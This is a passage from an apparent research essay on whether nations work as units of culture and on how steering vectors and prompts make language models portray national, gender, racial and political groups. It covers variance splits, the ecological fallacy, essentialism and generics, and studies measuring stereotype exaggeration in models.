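Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average squared distance from their mean. When the numbers come from people in several countries, the total splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = Σ *p*ₖ(*m*ₖ − *m*)² + Σ *p*ₖ*s*ₖ²

Here *p*ₖ is country *k*'s share of the people, *m*ₖ is its average, *s*ₖ² is the variance among its people, and *m* is the overall average. The first sum is the between-country variance, which is zero if every country has the same average. The second sum is the within-country variance, which is zero if all the people within each country give the same answer.

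Suppose five people in country A rate the importance of tradition at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and five people in country B rate it at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The country averages are 5 and 6, and the overall average is 5.5. Each country's average differs from the overall average by 0.5, so the between-country variance is 0.25. The variance within each country is 2. Differences between the countries therefore account for 0.25 of the total variance of 2.25, or 11 percent.

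The two countries differ on average, but four of the five scores in each also occur in the other. If we pair every person in A with every person in B, the person from B scores higher in 15 of the 25 pairs, lower in 6 and the same in 4. Knowing someone's country helps only a little in guessing their score.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Real figures for individuals are often lower than in this example. Hofstede acknowledged that nationality accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variance in answers to his survey. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) cites a later recalculation of his data that put the figure for values at roughly 2 to 4 percent. According to studies cited in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, values and personality traits vary 9 to 15 times more within countries than between them, which would mean that differences between countries account for about 6 to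 10 percent of the total variability.

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's dimensions or compatible ones. They sorted the samples into 32 countries and regions and found that differences between these accounted for 16 to 21 percent of the variance. They conclude that about 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries, but their data points are averages of study samples, not individual people's answers. This means that samples from the same country, such as one of students and one of managers, often had different averages. Some of that difference may come from how the studies were done, although the researchers adjusted for the questionnaire each one used.

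Occupation often explained more of the variation among the samples than country did. With only seven categories, it accounted for about half of the variance in power distance. Country explained more of the variance in what Hofstede called masculinity, a preference for competition and success over care and quality of life (18.5 percent, against 12.8 for occupation). Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work-related values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away.

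They also report that economic freedom and long-term unemployment accounted for nearly half the variance in power distance. These comparisons are harder to accept as evidence against using nations as stand-ins for cultures, because both measures describe whole countries. If the samples are the same, merging countries into a few groups can't account for more variance than keeping them separate. The groups' advantage must come from something else, such as countries that changed over time, gaps in the data, or the pooling of all Arab countries into one region.

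This applies only to values. Taras and colleagues say country may be the best dividing line for language, customs and artifacts. Their figures are therefore a reason not to assume that a boy in a story set in Bangalore returns his extra change for a distinctively Indian reason, but they are no objection to localizing the story by having him stop for tea after cricket.

A low share of variance between countries can also mean that people everywhere agree. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that people share within a country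 but that differs between countries.

*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* tested whether people in different countries mean different things by the same value by asking them for concrete examples. In most cases the examples varied more within countries than between them, and participants could reliably match most examples from another country to the right value.

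Taras and colleagues argue that migration, travel and global media are blurring the differences between countries. If these forces were also making each population more mixed in its values, disagreement within countries should be growing. *Worldwide divergence of values* found no such general trend; disagreement seems to be rising in some countries and falling in others.

### Why nations reappear in averages

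Other researchers find clear national patterns in the same kind of survey. In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) used World Values Survey data to statistically group 299 regions within 28 countries by similarity. The regions mostly grouped by country, rather than mixing freely across borders as would be expected if national culture meant nothing. Even in sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew many of the borders, 58 of the 64 regions clustered with others from their own country.

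Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue in *On "Nationology"* that culture is by definition collective, so differences between individuals are the wrong test of it. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that pulls people toward a center without making them identical. When they averaged people's values by town or region, nations captured most of the remaining variation, which they call the "miracle of aggregation".

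Suppose that the invented countries A and B each have many towns, that every town is a random mix of its country's people, and that a researcher averages the answers of 50 people in each town. Averaging cancels out most of the individual differences, so the variance among town averages within a country is only 2/50, or 0.04, while the variance between the countries is still 0.25. Countries now account for 0.25 out of 0.29, or 86 percent, of the variance among town averages, although nobody's answer has changed.

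Both sides can therefore be right, because the 11 percent and 86 percent figures measure different things. A government can use national averages to compare opinion in two countries. But if a model's only information about a user is that they live in Turkey, it has to make a prediction about one person, so the figure for individuals matters.

Averaging doesn't guarantee that nations will stand out. If towns within a country also had lasting differences, with a variance of 0.25, the countries' share would fall to 46 percent. The result of Akaliyski and colleagues is therefore evidence that towns and regions mostly differ less within nations than between them. But with enough people in each average, even a tiny difference between countries can produce clean clusters, so the clusters alone don't show that the difference is large.

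They also do not show that the nation is the only useful unit. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* applied a similar standard to 60 regions of Russia, with 18,768 respondents. The regions met this standard, and they differed along a dimension of individualism and collectivism much like the one that separates countries.

Averaging explains only part of the disagreement. Akaliyski and colleagues report that ethnic, linguistic, religious and sociodemographic groups add almost nothing to what nations explain. That is hard to reconcile with the strong results for occupation, unless the difference comes from the samples. The World Values Survey is designed to represent whole populations, while Taras and colleagues pooled many samples of particular kinds of people, such as students or managers. If linguistic groups add so little, the language labels in *CulturePark* lose information by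 grouping Argentina with Mexico.

### The ecological fallacy

Country averages can also mislead about how two attitudes are related. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for group averages also holds for the people in the groups. In the invented data below, the first number in each cell is a person's respect for authority and the second is their willingness to help neighbors.

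| Country | Three people | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| B | (3, 5), (4, 4), (5, 3) | (4, 4) |
| C | (5, 7), (6, 6), (7, 5) | (6, 6) |

Across the three country averages, respect for authority and helpfulness have a correlation of +1. Within every country, the correlation is −1, and the people who respect authority most are the least helpful. Pooling all nine people also hides this negative relationship, because the correlation is then +0.6.

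Suppose a developer wants a model to play someone from country B whose respect for authority is 5. The pattern across countries predicts a helpfulness of 5, but the real person scores 3. Raising one trait in the profile would push the other in the wrong direction for every person in the table.

Hofstede's dimensions carry this risk because of how researchers find them. *Cultures and Persons* explains that the classic studies averaged each survey question by nation, then looked for questions whose national averages rose and fell together. The resulting scores come from individuals' answers but do not represent individuals. Hofstede told his critics that his framework was suitable only for comparing nations. Li and colleagues nonetheless use his national scores as the correct answers for their fine-tuned models and for the people who learned from those models. A model that matches the scores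 reproduces country averages but could still be wrong about which values go together in one person.

### One set of answers or several

Cultural consensus theory, the basis of the analysis Brumann recommends, can show whether people in a country disagree in many scattered ways or belong to a few camps, which neither an average nor a variance can show. For questions with a rating scale, researchers calculate how strongly each pair of people's answers correlate. They then look for factors, the underlying patterns that account for those correlations. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much it accounts for, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of people.

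If four people's answers all correlate at 0.8, the first factor has an eigenvalue of 3.4 out of a total of 4, or 85 percent, and the other three have 0.2 each. This pattern indicates one shared set of answers. If the four form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and 0 between them, the first two factors have eigenvalues of 1.8, or 45 percent each, which indicates two sets of answers. If nobody's answers correlate with anyone else's, all four factors have eigenvalues of 1 and there is no consensus.

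Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to models. They sorted ten countries by ethnic diversity, classing Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands as single-culture and Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States as multi-culture. They steered ten models toward each country with six prompts and compared the resulting 60 sets of answers per country with those of real respondents. The models, which included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, are older than today's best.

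For each of 12 topics in the World Values Survey, they estimated one consensus among the people and another among the models, and measured how often the two matched. They also subtracted the share of variance that the first factor explained for the people from the share it explained for the models. A positive difference means the models agreed with one another more than the people did. These are the results for four of the topics.

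| Topic | Same answer, single-culture | Same answer, multi-culture | Difference in variance explained, single-culture | Difference in variance explained, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +0.176 | +0.167 |
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +0.121 | +0.228 |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +0.150 | +0.202 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | 44% | −0.305 | −0.031 |

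On religion and corruption, the models' answers mostly matched the human consensus but overstated its strength. On science and technology, their answers agreed with one another more than people's did, but usually differed from the human consensus. On happiness, the models lacked the clear consensus that people had in single-culture countries. After correction for multiple tests, happiness was the only topic where the difference in variance explained clearly depended on whether the country was single-culture or multi-culture.

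The 60 sets of answers come from ten models and six wordings, with the models' randomness turned off. No prompt included an instruction to simulate 60 different citizens, so the answers are not a simulated population. Strong agreement among them shows that different models represent a country similarly, which is not quite the same as one model portraying that country's citizens as too alike.

The method is also weak where it would be most useful, because it would make a country divided into two opposed camps look moderate. Pothugunta and Lalor score how close each person is to the consensus by taking the absolute value of the person's weight on the first factor. Suppose one person answers three questions 1, 5, 1 and another answers 5, 1, 5. Their weights are equal and opposite, so they get the same score, and the formula averages their answers into a consensus of 3, 3, 3, which neither of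 them chose. Such exact opposites may be rare in a real survey, but the formula would average two opposed camps in a similar way.

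## Essentialism, and whether a steering direction assumes an essence

Essentialists believe that the members of a group share an underlying nature. Survey data can show how alike the members are, but not whether they share such a nature. Steering can seem to build this belief into a model, because it applies the same vector for "Turkish" whatever the model is writing about.

### Belief in a hidden nature

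In 1989, the psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony used the term "psychological essentialism" for people's tendency to think that things have stable underlying properties that make them what they are. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (2025) describes an experiment in which Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman told preschool children about a kangaroo adopted by goats and asked whether it would be good at hopping or good at climbing. The children consistently chose hopping, as if something inside the kangaroo mattered more than its upbringing.

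People can hold this belief without knowing what the essence is. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, call the essence a placeholder, which people in different cultures fill in differently, for example with blood or genes. The theory describes how people think and doesn't imply that social groups have essences. Someone who thinks the Indian caste system is a fact of nature, rather than a product of history, essentializes caste.

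In 2000, Nick Haslam, Louis Rothschild and Donald Ernst published ratings of 40 social categories on nine elements of essentialism. The ratings fell along two independent dimensions. One was how far people saw a category as a natural kind, a division that exists in nature. The other was how far they saw it as a tightly unified group whose members share a core. For example, someone may consider left-handed people a natural kind without expecting them to have much else in common, or consider a political sect tightly unified without thinking anyone is born a member. A model could therefore essentialize a nation by portraying it as a single unit, without mentioning ancestry.

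Rhodes and colleagues divide essentialism differently, into the belief that a category is a real kind, with strict boundaries and hidden similarities, and the belief that some underlying cause, such as genes, makes people members of it. Under both schemes, a person can hold one part and reject the other.

Essentialism resembles statistical generalizations, stereotypes and legal categories, but it differs from each of them. Suppose a survey finds that 60 percent of Norwegians and 10 percent of Brazilians ski every winter. That is a statistical generalization, and whether it's true doesn't depend on the reason for the gap. Someone who learns that a new colleague is Norwegian and assumes from that alone that she skis is applying a stereotype. Norwegian citizenship is a legal category, and a Brazilian can acquire it without learning to ski. An essentialist thinks that a child of Norwegian parents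 who grows up in Brazil would still be drawn to snow, much as the kangaroo was expected to hop among the goats.

A steering vector is an average difference, so mathematically it is closest to a statistical generalization. It is harder to determine what people take it to mean, and research on ordinary language suggests that people easily conclude more than the evidence supports.

### How generic sentences pass on essentialism

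A generic is a sentence about a category as a whole, such as "Italians eat pasta" or "a boy doesn't cry". It doesn't specify how many members it covers, which makes it hard to refute. In an example from Rhodes and colleagues, people who know that 25 percent of Democrats and only 5 percent of Republicans support affirmative action will accept "Democrats support affirmative action" but reject "Most Democrats support affirmative action". Listeners who hear only the generic tend to assume that it's true of many members, so a modest difference can seem larger as people repeat the sentence.

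In 2012, Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek tested whether generics also spread essentialist beliefs, and other researchers have since used similar designs. Participants learn about an invented people, the Zarpies, through a series of individuals who each have an odd trait. Some hear "Zarpies love to eat flowers", others "This Zarpie loves to eat flowers", and others "This one loves to eat flowers". Those who hear the generics are more likely to think that Zarpies are born loving flowers, would grow up to eat them in any surroundings, and couldn't love crackers instead. The effect appears in children and adults and lasts at least several days.

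The 2012 study also tested the reverse and found that parents whom the researchers had led to see Zarpies in essentialist terms used more generics when talking about Zarpies with their children. Parents can therefore pass on an essentialist belief without stating it.

For young children, the form of a sentence can matter more than its content. In one experiment, children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because someone teaches them to paint it. They still essentialized Zarpies more than children who heard the same explanation about a single Zarpie. In another, children heard one speaker say "Zarpies have striped hair" and a second speaker disagree. Children became more essentialist when the second speaker answered "No they don't!" than when the answer was "No, this Zarpie has striped hair". In the first exchange, both speakers assumed that one can generalize about Zarpies, even though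 they disagreed about the hair.

Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, found a weaker link between generics and essentialism. They taught 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about a new group, using generics about either biological or cultural properties. The children always concluded that the properties were not accidental, but the 4- and 5-year-olds attributed them to upbringing, while older children attributed them to upbringing or an essence depending on the kind of property. Rhodes and colleagues accept that a generic's content also affects how adults interpret it, and suggest that generics may promote belief in a real kind more reliably than belief in an inner cause. On either view, people who hear a generic infer that the pattern has some systematic explanation.

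These findings are a reason to check the grammar of steered output as well as its accuracy. The training data for *CulturePark* contained generics, such as the sentence about "the Arabian" and his parents' happiness. The story of Biren and his tea describes one boy, so it's closer to "this Zarpie". But most of the research on how generics lead to essentialism was done with relatively well-off, majority-race children in the United States, and the Zarpie experiments used an invented group. It's hard to infer from this research how much a chatbot's generics would change an adult's view of a real country.

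### From one direction to one essence

Essentialists believe that a hidden reality causes a group's many visible features, and steering a model with a group vector works in a similar way. Adding one vector to the model's hidden activations changes the food, festivals and opinions in its output together. The same vector is added whether the speaker is supposed to be a farmer or a professor. A critic could therefore call the method essentialist, because it treats the group as if its members shared a common core.

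A steering vector does resemble an essence, but it affects the model's text, not how people in Turkey behave. A researcher can use the vector without believing that anything similar exists inside Turkish people. The critic therefore needs to show either that the method works only if Turkish people share an essence, or that it portrays them as if they did.

Some evidence for a single direction comes from classifiers that detect a group from the model's hidden state. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) chose their gender vector partly by how well it separated sentences the model classed as feminine from those it classed as masculine. In eight models, a sentence's position along this vector had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.98 with how strongly the model favored one gender. But Cyberey et al. assumed from the start that gender lies on a single line from feminine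 to masculine. The result shows that this line fits the model's own classification well. They acknowledge that the line oversimplifies gender and leaves out non-binary identities.

Even a perfect classifier would show a difference rather than an essence, because many small differences add up. Suppose two groups differ on each of *d* independent traits by δ standard deviations, and that each trait follows a bell curve. The best classifier then guesses a person's group correctly with probability

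accuracy = Φ(δ√*d*/2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If δ is 0.2, one trait gives an accuracy of 54 percent, barely better than a coin toss. With 100 such traits, accuracy rises to 84 percent, and with 400 it reaches 98 percent. The groups still overlap almost completely on every trait, and no trait is common to all the members of either. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a classifier has plenty of small differences to combine.

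### What the same shift does to different speakers

Adding the same vector for every simulated speaker doesn't by itself make them alike. If five speakers score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 along the steering direction, adding 2 to each score gives 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The average rises, but the differences between the speakers stay the same.

Those differences can shrink later, when the model turns its hidden state into an answer. A model that has to answer yes or no computes a score for each word, subtracts the no score from the yes score, and converts the result into a probability. If the results for three speakers are −2, 0 and 2, their chances of saying yes are 12, 50 and 88 percent. If steering raises every result by 3, the chances become 73, 95 and 99 percent. Strong steering can therefore make a group's answers more alike even when it preserves the differences between the speakers' scores.

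Some other ways of applying a vector do remove variety directly. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) first moves each input to a neutral point along the gender or race direction, then adds a shift. If the neutral point is 0 and the shift is 2, the five speakers who scored 3 to 7 all end up at 2, though they can still differ in other directions. This suits the paper's purpose of testing whether a model's decisions change when only gender or race changes. If someone used the method to portray women, it would make every woman equally feminine.

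Adding the same steering vector to every prompt assumes that being Turkish makes the same difference to a farmer as to a professor. This is often doubtful, but statisticians make the same assumption when they add a single number for each country to a prediction. Assuming that the effect is uniform does not require assuming that it comes from a shared nature.

### Values that move together

The claim that traits come as a bundle has more experimental support. *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026) tests whether steering can move models along one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map without moving them along the other. Dang and Masud turned ten World Values Survey questions into two-option dilemmas about family, work and law. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support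 or oppose the change. They measured the probabilities the model gave to the two options instead of asking for its opinions, because models often refuse such questions or answer neutrally.

They built a vector for each axis from 300 dilemmas and tested it on another 300. The models were small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 3 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the countries they compared them with were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. To measure the side effect of steering, Dang and Masud used what they call the entanglement ratio:

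*E* = |movement on the other axis| / |movement on the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means only the intended axis moved, and a ratio of 1 means both moved equally. The ratios ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 in the May 2026 version of the study. An extended version from June, *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, gives separate figures for each model, with the vector alone and with a prompt describing a person from the country.

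| Model | All dilemmas, vector alone | All dilemmas, vector and prompt | Workplace, vector alone | Workplace, vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gemma | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The prompt reduced the side effect overall, most clearly for Llama, but not in workplace dilemmas. The figures in the second and fourth columns need some caution because the country descriptions look unreliable. Mexico's describes a man named Mateo as "Not at all happy", and Denmark's describes Soren as "Not very happy". Both countries usually report high levels of happiness, so the researchers may have read the survey's answer scale backward.

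Dang and Masud suggest that the bundling may partly reflect a real pattern in human values. Using survey data, they calculated a correlation of 0.474 between countries' positions on the two axes. They link this to modernization theory, which holds that economic development moves societies toward both secular and self-expression values. In the May version, they conclude that the models have learned the two axes as a single feature and call this a validation of the models' match to human data. In the June version, they more cautiously describe the bundling as "not necessarily an artifact" and acknowledge that it limits precise control.

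The correlation is too weak to justify moving the two axes together this much, since one axis accounts for only 22 percent of the variation between countries on the other. If countries are equally spread out on both axes, a country that is one point higher on the first is, on average, 0.47 points higher on the second. Steering with the vectors alone moved the second axis by 0.72 to 0.81 points for every point on the first. The ratio also doesn't reflect direction, so it would be just as high if steering toward self-expression made a model more religious.

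The correlation is also between country averages, so using it to justify bundling in a simulated person would be an ecological fallacy. Researchers would need the correlation among individuals within each country.

Some of the bundling may come from the dilemmas. A vector built from them may shift more than one value because each choice involves more than one. Choosing between religious and elective holidays, for example, involves faith but also personal choice, which is close to self-expression. For the June version, the researchers asked 65 Vietnamese people both the original survey questions and matching dilemmas. The two sets of answers were significantly correlated for six of the ten questions, but one of those correlations, on trust, was negative (−0.30).

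The experiment also shows that a constant shift inside the model can affect its answers differently in different settings. In the May version, a vector for the survival and self-expression axis moved Qwen's answers 0.15 points toward self-expression in workplace dilemmas and 0.22 points toward survival in legal ones. Averaged over all the dilemmas, the answers hardly moved along that axis. If the vector represented a single essence that showed itself everywhere, it should at least move answers in the same direction in each setting.

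These experiments suggest that a national vector, which changes many things at once, will probably add traits that nobody chose. They don't show that a vector for "Indian" contains an essence, since the vectors they used represented values rather than nations. Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that models store cultural knowledge in "decoupled" structures, so knowledge about cultures may be easier to separate than values.

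Traits that occur together also have ordinary explanations. Dang and Masud attribute them to economic development, an outside cause that can change within a generation. Essentialism adds that some inner nature of Indians or Danes causes the traits to occur together, but a correlation is not evidence of that.

### What the training text puts into the vector

The text researchers use to build a vector is the stronger reason for concern. For their gender vector, Cyberey and colleagues used sentences that ChatGPT had written with gender-coded words, including adjectives for stereotypically masculine or feminine traits. Some of the sentences contradicted the stereotypes. In half of the dataset, the researchers replaced explicit gender terms with neutral ones, then asked the model which gender each sentence described. Without words like "she" or "he", the model had to rely on its other associations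 with men and women.

The method then weights each sentence by the model's probability of answering "female" minus its probability of answering "male", so sentences the model is more confident about count more. Suppose two sentences contain no gendered words, and the difference is 0.6 for one about a gentle person and 0.2 for one about a punctual person. The sentence about the gentle person counts three times as much toward the feminine side of the vector. Stereotypes can therefore shape the direction even if every sentence is labeled correctly.

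Stereotyped data can be useful for finding and reducing a model's stereotypes. When Cyberey and colleagues used the vector to remove the gender signal from a small Qwen model, the gap between masculine and feminine names shrank for most of the job titles they examined, which included nurse and software engineer. But if a developer used the same vector to make a character sound like a woman, the character would partly reflect the model's stereotype of women.

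Cyberey and colleagues built the race vector in their audit from differences in dialect. They used two sources. One was a set of Twitter posts in African American Language, a variety of English common among Black Americans, with human translations into the mainstream English common among white Americans. The other was a set of instructions machine-translated into African American Language. This method uses a way of writing as a stand-in for race, although many Black Americans don't write that way. The model also often associated a sentence with a different group from the one in its label. The researchers acknowledge that their treatment of race and gender "grossly oversimplifies" both.

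To check how much the choice of text mattered, they built a second set of vectors from texts in which people wrote as themselves and as someone of another race. They compared the old and new vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.86 to 0.97 for the gender vectors. For the race vectors, it was 0.68 to 0.84 in three models and only 0.58 in a fourth, Saul-7B, though its two vectors came from different layers. At a similarity of 0.70, only about half of each vector's squared length lies along the other's direction. The vectors may also agree partly because both contain stereotypes, since the second set of texts includes people's impressions of other races.

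The choice of text also changed the results of the audit. In one test, the models decided whether to convict a defendant whose own statement was the only evidence. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, the measured racial bias in convictions was 19.66 with the dialect vector and 4.62 with the other vector, although both were supposed to represent race.

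## Stereotypes and exaggerated differences between groups

A steering vector can pick up stereotypes even if researchers build it from accurate text. The risk comes from comparing groups, which emphasizes whatever sets a group apart, including traits that few of its members have. Some economists think people form many of their stereotypes the same way.

### Distinctive traits and common traits

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, start from representativeness, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group. The economists measure this with a ratio:

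*R* = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

Traits that are high in a group relative to other groups come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are. For example, people picture Floridians as old because the share of residents over 65 is higher, relative to the rest of the United States, than the share in any other age bracket. Only about 17 percent of Florida's residents are elderly, and the state's largest age bracket is 19 to 44.

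One version of the model multiplies each trait's true share *p* by its ratio raised to a power θ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

believed share = *pR*ᶿ / Σ *pR*ᶿ

If θ is 0, beliefs are accurate. Suppose 10 percent of a group and 1 percent of everyone else have red hair. At θ = 1, red hair gets a weight of 0.10 × 10 = 1, and all other colors together get 0.90 × (0.90/0.99) = 0.82, so a person believes that 55 percent of the group has red hair. At θ = 0.5, the figure is 27 percent, nearly three times the true share.

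Stereotypes are least accurate when two groups are much alike, because the groups then share their most common traits and differ only in uncommon ones. When groups are very different, the distinctive trait may also be the usual one, as blond hair is among Swedes. A group's stereotype also depends on which group it is compared with. People may think of red hair when they compare the Irish with other Europeans, but they are more likely to think of Catholicism when they compare them with the Scots.

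To test this dependence, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a group of 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. In the basic version, 13 of the girls wore purple shirts and 12 wore green. Some participants saw boys in the same colors, while others saw boys in purple and blue, so that only girls wore green. The proportion of participants who mistook a group's rarer color for its most common one was 35 percent in the first case and 46 percent in the second, although the girls' shirts were the same in both. Across all the experiments of this kind, the effect went in the predicted direction in five of six samples. In experiments on traits that have an order, such as low to high, it did so in only three of five.

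Bordalo and colleagues also compared what Americans believed about liberals and conservatives with what members of the two groups said about themselves. In 109 of 111 cases, people believed the gap was wider than it was. In the model, a simple equation describes the error:

believed average = (1 + γ) × group's true average − γ × comparison group's true average

If γ is 0, the belief is correct, and if it is positive, people overestimate the difference between the groups. The researchers don't claim that this happens with every group, and they cite many studies in which beliefs about race and gender were roughly accurate.

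### How subtraction can favor rare traits

Some ways of building steering vectors can have an effect similar to the one Bordalo and colleagues described in people. Khanuja and colleagues, for example, subtract the average for all other countries from a country's average. Suppose one trait occurs in 10 percent of texts about the country and 1 percent of texts about the others, while a second occurs in 90 and 88 percent. The differences are 9 and 2 percentage points, so the first trait contributes 4.5 times as much to the vector, although the second is nine times as common in texts about the country.

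Subtraction favors rare traits less than the ratio does. A trait found in 1 percent of texts about the country and 0.1 percent of the others has the same ratio as the first trait, 10, but a difference of only 0.9 points. Bordalo and colleagues note, however, that their result for similar groups doesn't depend on the ratio. Even if people judged traits by differences, at least one group's most distinctive trait would still not be its most common one.

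A vector dominated by rare traits doesn't necessarily exaggerate them. If the unsteered model writes like the average of the other countries, adding the difference at a strength of 1 would take the first trait from 1 to 10 percent and the second from 88 to 90, the correct levels. At a strength of 2, they would reach 19 and 92 percent, making the rare trait almost twice as common as it should be but leaving the common one nearly right. The same thing would happen at a strength of 1 if a prompt naming the country had already brought the model to the correct levels. This result matches the equation for human beliefs with γ = 1.

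This arithmetic assumes that the numbers inside the model translate directly into how often a trait appears in its output. Later layers could weaken or strengthen the effect, so researchers would need to count the traits in steered text to measure it.

### Models' estimates of American parties

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applied the same account to politics. The researchers asked six models, all now a few generations old, to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten issues from an American election survey. On health insurance, for example, 1 meant a government plan and 7 meant private insurance. The researchers compared the models' answers with the positions each party's supporters gave for themselves and with human respondents' guesses about the parties.

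The average γ was 0.44 for the human guesses, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro. Suppose Democrats average 3 on an issue and Republicans average 4.5. The Republican estimate would then be 5.2 for people, 5.8 for GPT-4, and 7.0, the end of the scale, for the other two models. Even the model with the lowest γ, Llama 3 8B at 0.59, exaggerated more than people did.

One weakness of the comparison is that the models placed the parties while the survey respondents placed themselves. A party may be more extreme than its supporters, so part of the gap could be accurate. But that can't explain why the models placed the parties at more extreme positions than people did, since both answered the same question.

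The results also varied widely by issue, and the exaggeration was smaller on a questionnaire about moral values, where γ ranged from 0.90 for Qwen2.5-72B to −0.33 for Llama 3 8B (a negative value means convergence). Jeoung and colleagues also measured whether the estimates moved toward the answers most distinctive of Republicans. On the election survey, this measure was negative for GPT-4's and Llama 2's estimates of Republicans. The study is therefore better evidence that models exaggerate party differences than that representativeness causes the exaggeration.

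Explaining the shortcut to the model before asking the question often helped. The researchers used an index that is high when a model's most distinctive answer for a party is also rare. For GPT-4 on the election survey, the explanation lowered the index from 115 to 27, compared with 18 for the real answers. For Llama 3 8B, it raised the index from 11 to 17.

### Two early tests on free text

Two studies from 2023 looked at free text, which can show how a model describes people, unlike answers on a seven-point scale. Both used OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

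In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The title refers to the linguistic idea that people name some categories explicitly and leave others as the default. American texts, for instance, often mention a person's race only if the person isn't white. The researchers collected 2,700 descriptions covering five ethnic groups and three genders, then looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of a group than in those of the defaults, which they took to be white people and men.

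The words for white people included "blue", "blond" and "fair". The words for Asian women included "petite" and "almond-shaped", for Latina women "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and for Black women "strength" and "resilience". None of the top words was negative, but Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise can still reduce a person to their group. They found similar patterns in stories, where martial arts was distinctive of Asian characters.

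Like the representativeness ratio, this method picks out words that are more common in descriptions of one group than in descriptions of others. A word can be listed without appearing in most of the group's descriptions, so the lists show how the portrayals differ rather than what a typical one is like. They also don't show whether the portrayals differ more than the real groups do.

The researchers compared the models' descriptions with those written by Black and white Americans in response to the same prompt, some describing themselves and some imagining that they belonged to the other group. The models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the people did. But GPT-3.5 used more words from the list of stereotypes about Black people when describing white people than when describing Black people, partly because that list includes "tall" and "athletic". Counting words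 is therefore a crude test, since it ignores what they mean in context.

The second study, by Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a definition of caricature with two parts. The first is individuation, which means that the reader can tell the portrayal apart from that of an unspecified person. The second is exaggeration, which means that the text has more of the features associated with the group and fewer of those associated with the topic. The test has three steps:

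1. The model writes two sets of comparison texts. In one, an unspecified "person" comments on the topic. In the other, a member of the group comments without being given a topic.
2. A classifier tries to distinguish the group member's comments on the topic from the unspecified person's. If it does no better than chance, the portrayal isn't a caricature.
3. The researchers find the words that distinguish the two sets of comparison texts and use them to define a line from the topic to the group. They then measure how closely the tested comments align with that line.

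The exaggeration score is

*E* = (*s* − *s*ₜ) / (*s*ₚ − *s*ₜ)

where *s* is the alignment of the tested comments, *s*ₜ that of the unspecified person's comments on the topic, and *s*ₚ that of the group member's comments without a topic. If these are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 0.75. In other words, the comments are three quarters of the way from being about the topic to being about the group.

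The researchers ran the test on GPT-4 with 15 kinds of person, collecting 100 texts for each combination of person and topic. The classifier could distinguish every kind of person from the unspecified person. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, the posts simulating a nonbinary person were mostly about identity. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, so the researchers advise users to ask specific questions.

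*CoMPosT* doesn't compare the simulations with what real people write. If nonbinary people do mention their identity more often when they discuss computers, an accurate simulation would also get a higher score. A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes either. GPT-4's simulated women had low scores, but one of them, asked to comment without being given a topic, praised her new vacuum cleaner. Cheng and colleagues consider uniformity one of the harms of caricature, but their score doesn't measure how much members of a group differ.

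### Stories in ten languages

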